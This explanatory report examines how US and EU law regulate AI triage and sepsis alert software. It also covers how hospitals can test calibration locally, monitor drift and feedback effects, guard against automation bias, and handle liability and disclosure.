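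In May 2026, the company Bayesian Health announced the first FDA 510(k) clearance of a continuous AI sepsis monitor, which screens every patient. Such tools had historically been outside FDA oversight, according to the company's press release, *Bayesian Health Receives First-Ever FDA Clearance For Continuous AI Sepsis Monitoring*, published by Health IT Outcomes. The release cites a study in which the alerts had a sensitivity of 82% and patients with sepsis were 18% less likely to die when clinicians acted on the alerts in time. The software may not account for the whole difference, because patients whose alerts get a quick response may differ from the others in ways that also affect survival.

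If Bayesian Health was the first to receive such clearance, Epic's sepsis alerts did not have it at that date, although hundreds of hospitals were already using them. Those alerts look like device functions under the current guidance.

| | Sepsis ImmunoScore | Epic's second sepsis model |
|---|---|---|
| FDA authorization | April 2024 | Apparently none by May 2026 |
| Patients scored | Those with suspected sepsis and a blood culture order | Patients in general, suspected or not |
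| Timing | Once per order | Repeatedly during the stay |
| Thresholds | Fixed by the maker | Chosen by the hospital |
| Local retraining | No | Optional |

Because of authorization, hospitals had test results from independent sites before they could buy the ImmunoScore. Epic's first model was in use for about three years before the Michigan researchers published their test. But hospitals can adapt Epic's unauthorized product to their own patients. The ImmunoScore's boundaries may suit some hospitals badly, and hospitals can't change them.

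### Two ways to be high-risk in the European Union

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, sets its strictest requirements for "high-risk" systems. It applies to companies that sell AI systems in the EU wherever they are based, including in the US (amended text in Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

A triage flag can be high-risk under the EU AI Act in two ways. First, Annex III lists high-risk uses of AI, including "emergency healthcare patient triage systems" and software that prioritizes ambulance dispatch. Second, AI that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, is high-risk if the device needs an assessment by an outside body under a product law listed in Annex I, such as the Medical Device Regulation. Software that informs diagnosis or treatment usually needs this assessment, and EU law has no close equivalent of the Cures Act exemption.

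The duties were due to start in August 2026 for Annex III and August 2027 for Annex I, but the technical standards were late. The amending law, the Digital Omnibus (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2026), moved the dates to 2 December 2027 for Annex III and 2 August 2028 for Annex I. They apply to the main kinds of flag as follows.

| Tool | Likely route | Duties start |
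|---|---|---|
| Recommends a triage level on arrival | Annex III, and usually a medical device too | 2 December 2027 |
| Ranks callers waiting for an ambulance | Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| Moves CT scans up a reading list | Medical device | 2 August 2028 |
| Warns of sepsis or deterioration on a ward | Medical device | 2 August 2028 |

The first row is the least certain, because triage-level software can come under both annexes. Under the Omnibus, the maker of such a product should follow the assessment procedure in the product law, here the Medical Device Regulation, but the Omnibus does not explicitly settle which compliance date applies. On a plain reading, a system listed in Annex III must comply from December 2027 even if it also comes under the other annex, so that is the safer date to plan for. A sepsis or CT flag could also move into this group if its maker sells it for prioritizing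 patients arriving at an emergency department.

The Act lets makers treat an Annex III system as not high-risk if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. Triage models are unlikely to qualify, because the exception never covers systems that profile individuals, and EU data-protection law defines profiling to include automated predictions about a person's health.

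A maker that lawfully sold at least one unit of a model before the relevant date can keep selling that model without new obligations until it significantly changes the design. This would give a company with an ageing sepsis model a reason not to improve it, particularly if the company was unsure whether retraining counts as a significant change.

### The duties and how they fit with device law

Under Article 9 of the AI Act, the maker must identify and reduce risks throughout the product's life. For a triage flag, these include harm to patients the software misses and to those it moves down the queue. Article 12 requires the system to keep logs automatically. A log of flags alone would be of little use for finding missed cases, so it would help if the maker also recorded predictions for unflagged patients.

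Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires makers to tell users how accurate the system is, which metrics measure that accuracy, and, where appropriate, how the system performs for particular groups. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy but doesn't specify a number. A maker could comply by reporting an AUROC and a sensitivity figure without reporting calibration.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires a design that people can effectively oversee. Staff must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret the output, and disregard or override it. This is easy when the software flags a patient, because the nurse can check whether the reasons fit, but when it doesn't, the nurse has no flag to override. Manufacturers could improve oversight by showing the estimated risk for every patient, or at least for those just below the threshold.

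These duties add to medical-device law, which already requires clinical evidence, risk management and monitoring after sale. Makers can combine the paperwork for both in one quality system and go through one assessment. The Omnibus also requires the European Commission to specify, by 2 August 2027, where the AI Act's duties can be limited because device law already gives equal protection. Until then, makers of triage flags cannot know exactly which duties will apply.

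The AI Act has a counterpart to the US change control plan. If a system continues to learn after sale, it does not need a new assessment for changes that the maker planned and the original assessment covered.

Checking calibration by ethnicity requires sensitive data that EU law normally restricts. An amendment now allows makers and users of AI systems to process such data as an exception, under strict safeguards, when they need it to detect or correct bias. The amendment permits hospitals to do this but explicitly creates no obligation to look for bias.

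### No proof of calibration at the hospital

Neither US nor EU law requires anyone to show that a model is calibrated at the hospital that uses it. The US rules for sepsis software come closest, because they require separate results for each study site and monitoring after sale. But a hospital that buys the product is usually not one of the study sites, and the maker can monitor sensitivity and specificity instead of calibration. The rules for CT flags concern accuracy and reading times.

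Article 10 of the EU AI Act requires training and test data to reflect the geographical and clinical setting where the maker intends the system to be used. This could reduce miscalibration, but a dataset that represents European emergency departments as a whole can still misrepresent a particular department. The forthcoming standards could include calibration among the accuracy measures, but they would more likely specify a test before sale than one at each hospital.

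This gap matters because a miscalibrated flag can pass every required test and still apply a threshold that nobody chose.

### Lighter or stricter rules

Critics argue that FDA's approach adds conditions that Congress never wrote. The Cures Act does not mention urgency, and Covington reports that the chairman of the Senate health committee was among those who objected to the 2022 guidance. FDA also offers little evidence for its claim that urgency increases automation bias. The guidance cites one conference paper from 2004, published by an aerospace institute. In the Yale study of TriageGO, nurses who often disagreed with the software performed worse than it did, so relying on software too little can also be a problem.

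The FDA's basic point is still hard to dismiss. A triage nurse with three minutes cannot examine how a random forest reached its estimate, and has no reason to try when no flag appears.

Industry groups stress the harm of delay. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce warns that badly designed rules for generative AI, whether too strict or too loose, could keep useful tools from patients and discourage investment. In Europe, MedTech Europe, which represents device makers, argues that medical-device law is already rigorous and that the AI Act adds paperwork without raising the standard. Lawmakers considered exempting medical devices from the Act's direct high-risk requirements, as they did with machinery, but Taylor Wessing's *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* explains that the final compromise kept them in. The industry's argument is strongest for duties that both laws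 impose, such as risk management, and weaker for logging and human oversight, which the AI Act spells out in more detail.

The case for stricter rules rests largely on Epic's first sepsis model, which hospitals used widely before independent researchers had tested it. A required test before sale might have shown that the model's alerts came late and that it relied on doctors' own orders. Such a test would have been less likely to show how much performance varied between hospitals, which only local testing can show.

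Regulators could address that problem by making it easier to adjust thresholds and probabilities after sale, provided someone first checks calibration on local patients. This would be less burdensome than requiring a new clearance for each change, but stricter than the present rules, which require no local check. Small hospitals would need help collecting enough cases for that check.

RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* reports that former FDA commissioner Scott Gottlieb has proposed a separate framework for models that academic medical centres build and use themselves. He wants Congress to regulate these models, but differently from commercial devices. Such centres have the records and statisticians to recalibrate a model, but a community hospital that buys one usually lacks them.

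Groups representing healthcare providers want FDA to hold the makers of generative AI devices responsible for safety and performance. They argue that the makers are best equipped to evaluate the tools, according to *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026). This is true of the model's design and its testing before sale, but the maker cannot measure calibration at a given hospital unless the hospital shares its patients' outcomes.

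## What a hospital must decide, monitor and answer for

Neither US nor EU law requires calibration checks at the hospital that uses a flag, so the hospital has to do them itself. It can do the first check before any nurse sees a flag.

### Running the model in silence

In silent mode, a model scores live patients but staff do not see the results. *STEP* (2026) describes software for such tests in pathology and specifies that the model stays frozen, or unchanged, during the trial. It cites a review that found 75 silent evaluations of medical AI in 16 countries.

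*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) shows how this step can reveal failures that earlier testing missed. The model used ultrasound images to predict which infants with a swollen kidney would need surgery. Its AUROC was 0.90 on images held back from the development data. In silent mode it was 0.50, no better than chance, and the software flagged all 523 kidneys. The new patients were younger, but adjusting for age hardly helped. Most of the drop came from a change in file format, because the model had been trained on JPEG images and the new ones were PNG files. Converting them raised the AUROC to 0.85.

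The threshold still didn't work as intended. It was meant to give a sensitivity of 90%, and on the original data specificity was 69%. After the repair, sensitivity was 98% and specificity was 32%. A hospital that checked only the recovered AUROC would have turned on a flag that went off for about two-thirds of patients with healthy kidneys.

A silent trial can also expose mistakes in which past patients developers included. *DEPLOYR*, which describes a system for running models inside medical records, gives the example of excluding patients for a reason that staff could know only later, even though a live model would have to score such patients.

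The hypothetical department would need to run the model silently for about a month to get a precise calibration curve. It should decide beforehand whether researchers who see an alarming prediction may warn staff. A warning could help the patient, but it would change the outcome the hospital is using to test the model.

Many hospitals use AI without testing it locally. *New guidance on responsible use of AI* (2026) reports that 61% of US hospitals using AI had checked its accuracy locally, and 44% had checked it for bias with their own data.

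### Decisions to sign before the flag goes live

Silent mode cannot show how staff will respond to the flag, so the hospital has to plan for this. The invented department might write the following plan.

| Decision | What the department writes down |
|---|---|
| Cost ratio and threshold | A missed case is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, so flag at 5% |
| Signatures | Heads of emergency medicine and nursing, with a review date |
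| Responder | A named nurse on each shift, and a deputy |
| Time limit | At the bedside within 15 minutes, or the flag goes to the senior doctor |
| No flag | Never a reason to lower a patient's priority |
| Outage | A visible "not running" notice, and a manual check of everyone waiting |
| Switch-off | PPV below 5% over four weeks, or one flag in five answered late |

The department expects 30 flags a day. If each takes ten minutes, they require five hours of nursing time, so the triage nurse cannot handle them in addition to triage.

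The rule about missing flags conflicts with software such as TriageGO, which can recommend a less urgent level than the nurse had in mind. A hospital that uses this function could require the nurse to choose a level first, and to lower it only for a reason based on the patient's condition.

During an outage, the screen shows no flags, just as it would if nobody in the waiting room were seriously ill. A partial failure is harder to notice. For example, if laboratory results stop reaching the model, it may still produce scores, but ones that are too low.

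The 5% switch-off limit follows from the cost ratio, because at that PPV the hospital would do as well with no flag. Since the department expects a PPV of 16%, it should investigate long before the PPV falls to 5%. It will find few examples to learn from. The review *Clinical AI Beyond Development* found little direct evidence on how organizations monitor, adapt and retire their models.

### What to count, and how often

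The flag rate is the quickest measure to check because it can be calculated without waiting for patient outcomes. The department expects 210 flags a week from 1,400 visits, and with normal random variation the count would usually fall between about 185 and 235. If an update tripled every patient's odds, the count would rise to 560, and staff would notice within a day. A drop in the count is more dangerous because staff don't report alerts they never see.

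PPV takes longer to assess. With 210 flags a week, a true PPV of 16% could appear as 11% or 21% in a single week, so the department should judge it over at least four weeks.

Sensitivity is the hardest to measure, because someone has to look for missed cases among patients the software did not flag. If a clinician reviewed 100 randomly chosen unflagged patients each week, the 1,300 reviews done over 13 weeks would find about 12 missed cases. Scaling that up to all unflagged patients gives a sensitivity of 75%, but the true figure could be from about 64% to 86%. The department can also check every unflagged patient who died, went to intensive care or came back within three days. These checks find the most harmful misses but cannot by themselves give the overall rate of missed cases. The reviewer should not know which patients were flagged, since that could influence the diagnosis.

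Checking calibration by age, sex and race requires even more cases. A large department can realistically compare predicted and observed cases in each group every quarter, if it combines several quarters of data for the smallest groups.

### How a successful flag can look like a bad one

Once staff act on a flag, they change the outcomes that the hospital uses to judge it. Suppose 1,000 ward patients each have a 20% risk of needing intensive care under ordinary treatment. The model predicts that risk correctly, the hospital flags anyone at 15% or more, and early treatment prevents half of the transfers. The hospital then records 100 transfers instead of 200. The flag's positive predictive value is 10%, and the model appears to overestimate risk twofold.

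In general, if early treatment prevents a share *e* of events, patients with untreated risk *p* will have an observed frequency of *p* × (1 − *e*). Recalibrating the model to these records will lower the predicted risk from 20% to 10%. The patients then fall below the threshold, staff stop treating them early, and the 200 transfers happen again.

In *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models in Health Care Settings*, Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2023) used 130,000 intensive care admissions to simulate clinicians acting on a model's predictions of death and saving some patients. They then retrained the model on the resulting records. With sensitivity held at 90%, a single retraining lowered specificity by 9 to 39%, depending on how effective the treatment was and how often clinicians followed the model's predictions.

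A visible flag can also make its predictions look more accurate than they are. The Tufts study counted sepsis only when staff had ordered a culture and antibiotics. A visible flag would prompt some of those orders, so more flagged patients would meet that definition, while similar patients without a flag might never get the tests. The problem is smaller for a brain bleed on a CT scan, because the bleed is already there when the software raises the flag.

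The hospital should keep the data from silent mode because the flag has not affected them. It should also record when each flag appeared and when treatment began. It can measure the flag's effect by comparing patients just above and below the threshold, as *DEPLOYR* recommends and Stanford did with its deterioration alert. Where the benefit is uncertain, the hospital could withhold a random share of flags, with ethical approval. The withheld group would show both the untreated risk and the effect of responding.

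### When the patients change

Drift can be sudden. At the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, the share of patients setting off Epic's sepsis alert more than doubled in three weeks. The same relative rise would take the invented department from 210 flags a week to 490, far more than its named nurse could handle. The department could not tell from the count alone whether the patients were sicker or the model was wrong. Either way, it would need more responders or a temporary threshold change, and someone with the authority to decide that day.

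A hospital can also monitor the model's inputs, which arrive long before outcomes do. In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts for the Responsible Deployment of Clinical AI Models*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) tested this on a model that predicted death within two weeks, using the records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals. They compared new inputs with old ones and found that updating the model when the data changed improved its performance during the pandemic. But they used past records, in which no clinician had acted on the model's predictions. A hospital that updates a live model this way also has to account for outcomes that changed because clinicians acted on its flags.

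### Clinicians shown a wrong answer

Experiments suggest that having a clinician make the final decision is a weak safeguard when the model is wrong. Hospitals often cite this safeguard in response to doubts about a model.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms, each with a suggestion that supposedly came from AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists classified 80% of the scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Accuracy fell less among the most experienced radiologists, from 82% to 46%.

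In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested whether explaining a model's predictions helps clinicians. They gave 457 hospital clinicians written cases of patients with acute breathing failure and asked how likely each of three causes was. Some cases came with predictions from a reasonably accurate model, and others with predictions from a model that was deliberately biased, for example to favour pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. Half the clinicians also saw a heat map of the areas of the chest X-ray that had supposedly influenced the model.

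| What clinicians saw | Diagnostic accuracy |
|---|---|
| No AI | 73.0% |
| Accurate model | 75.9% |
| Accurate model with explanation | 77.4% |
| Biased model | 61.7% |
| Biased model with explanation | 63.9% |

The biased model's harm was much larger than the accurate model's benefit. The biased model's heat maps highlighted areas irrelevant to the diagnosis, which could have warned the clinicians, but showing the maps led to only a small improvement that could be due to chance. Explanations in words, like TriageGO's, may be easier to check.

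Both experiments used cases on a screen, where mistakes harmed nobody. At a real bedside, clinicians can examine the patient and may be more careful, but they also have less time and more interruptions. In the Yale study of TriageGO, the nurses who usually agreed with the software did better than the software alone, so review can catch errors in practice.

### What a reviewer needs

A nurse can catch a wrong flag only with information that the model lacks. The 71-year-old woman's nurse can see that she looks grey, but a reviewer in another room with only her recorded vital signs has little basis for disagreeing with the software. Forming an opinion before seeing the score also helps keep the nurse's judgement independent, but the score may then change almost nothing, as in the Maastricht trial. A hospital could ask the nurse to record a triage level first. If the software then raised a flag,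 the nurse would have to look at the patient again but would not have to agree with the flag.

The reviewer also needs time and authority. If the department's flags rose from 30 to 80 a day, reviewing each one for ten minutes would take more than 13 hours of nursing time a day. A nurse under that pressure will accept or dismiss flags without checking them. Nurses should be able to raise a patient's priority without permission, whatever the software shows. They should also be able to dismiss a flag if they give a brief reason.

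Auditing those decisions shows whether the review works. Suppose nurses dismiss 60 flags in a week without going to the bedside. If two of those patients turn out to have the condition, the rate is 3%, below the hospital's 5% threshold for an evaluation, so the dismissals were reasonable as a group. If six do, the rate is 10%, and nurses are dismissing too many flags. A dismissal rate near zero is also a warning sign when five out of six flags are false alarms.

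Clinician review can change many decisions made with AI. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) describes a Medicare pilot in which AI helps decide whether to approve treatments in advance. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests. Clinicians then approved more than half of the rest, which raised the figure to 84%. The equivalent in triage would be to review patients without a flag, but hospitals usually ask staff to check the flagged ones.

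### Who answers for a missed or dismissed flag

Courts have decided few cases about clinical AI, so ordinary negligence law is the best guide in the United States. The test is whether a clinician acted as a reasonably careful colleague would have. Following or overriding a flag does not by itself decide whether the clinician was negligent. A hospital can be liable for its employees' mistakes and for its own, such as never assigning anyone to respond to flags. The software's maker can be liable for a defective design or an inadequate warning, although US courts have not always treated software as a product. A revised EU directive expressly treats software as a product and covers products sold from 9 December 2026.

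In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025), Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues studied how jurors might view a dismissed flag. Participants read about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. The share who sided with the patient was 56% when no AI was involved, 73% when AI had flagged the bleed, and 50% when AI had also missed it. Telling participants how often the software's flags were false made them less likely to blame the radiologist for overruling the flag.

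The participants were online volunteers judging a short vignette, whereas real jurors hear experts and deliberate. Still, the results suggest that clinicians have a legal reason to follow every flag, which would add to over-triage. A hospital can reduce this pressure by documenting the flags' PPV and accepting responsibility for the threshold that triggers them.

Any later inquiry will depend on what the hospital recorded. For each patient, the record should include the model version, the inputs, the predicted probability and the threshold. It should also show who saw any flag, when they saw it and what they did. The hospital should keep predictions for unflagged patients too, because otherwise nobody could tell whether the model predicted a low risk or a flag failed to reach the screen.

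US hospitals must report a death to the FDA and the manufacturer within ten working days if a medical device may have contributed to it. This rule doesn't cover near misses, and staff may not realize that it could cover an alert built into the record system. The Joint Commission and Coalition for Health AI's *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare* (2025) advises hospitals to treat harm and near misses involving AI like other patient-safety events. It also recommends reporting them confidentially to an outside body so that other hospitals can learn from them. A case the software missed can easily look like slow triage, so the incident form should include a field for what the software predicted.

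Under the same guidance, hospitals should notify patients, when appropriate, if AI directly affects their care, and seek consent where relevant. Seeking consent for a flag at triage is impractical, but hospitals can post a notice in the waiting room and add a line to the discharge papers. A Texas law that took effect in January 2026 requires providers to disclose the use of AI in treatment. In an emergency, they must do so as soon as reasonably possible. If a flag fails and the patient is harmed, the hospital should also explain what happened.

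### US rules and guidance for the hospital

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bars discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. A 2024 regulation applies this ban to tools that support decisions about patient care. It covers paper triage flowcharts as well as software, as Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions to Use of Automated and Non-Automated Patient Care* explains. Since May 2025, hospitals have had to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use any of these characteristics as inputs, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from their use.

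Most triage models use age, so the duty to search for risky tools applies to them. The regulation does not ban such inputs or set a test for calibration or error rates. A model without race as an input can still learn from biased admission decisions. The general ban on discrimination covers that model, but the duty to search does not. A federal court has since struck down parts of the regulation. LeadingAge's *HHS no longer enforcing prohibition against gender identity discrimination* (2026) describes those parts as the ones that extended the ban on sex discrimination to gender identity, so the duties for decision-support tools remain.

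Since January 2025, federal rules have required makers of certified record software to give users 31 facts about each predictive tool they supply, including its training data, validation and known limits, and to manage the tool's risks. Nonalgorithmic reports that a new rule ends both requirements on 28 December 2026. The agency responsible found that clinicians rarely opened this information during care and that compliance discouraged investment. ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), the text of the rule, presents the wider package as a way to reduce burdens on developers and encourage innovation.

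Most public comments on the transparency change opposed it, and the California Department of Justice (2026) called it a step backwards for accountability. Some commenters argued that the main readers of the information were the hospital staff who choose and oversee software, not clinicians at the bedside. That objection is persuasive for urgent flags, because a buyer who knows how common sepsis was in the training data can anticipate a threefold error in the odds, even though a nurse with a waiting patient has no use for the sepsis rate. Hospitals can still demand the information and notice of every update in their contracts, though a small hospital has little power to insist.

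Guidance from the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) fills part of the gap. The two organizations ask hospitals to set up a body to oversee AI, question vendors about testing and bias, monitor tools according to their risk, and train staff, but they set no numerical standards. CHAI (2026) published more detailed playbooks in May, and the Joint Commission then launched a certification. Fierce Healthcare's *Joint Commission launches voluntary AI certification program for healthcare organizations* notes that the certification is voluntary and does not cover individual products. A certified hospital could therefore still use a badly calibrated flag.

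Nearly two-thirds of US hospitals have fewer than 100 beds, according to *New guidance on responsible use of AI*, and many lack the expertise for an independent audit. A hospital with a tenth of the invented department's visits would need about ten months to collect enough cases for a precise calibration curve. The guidance allows vendors or other outside partners to help with monitoring. A small hospital that uses such help should keep its own copy of the predictions and outcomes so that someone other than the vendor can check the results.
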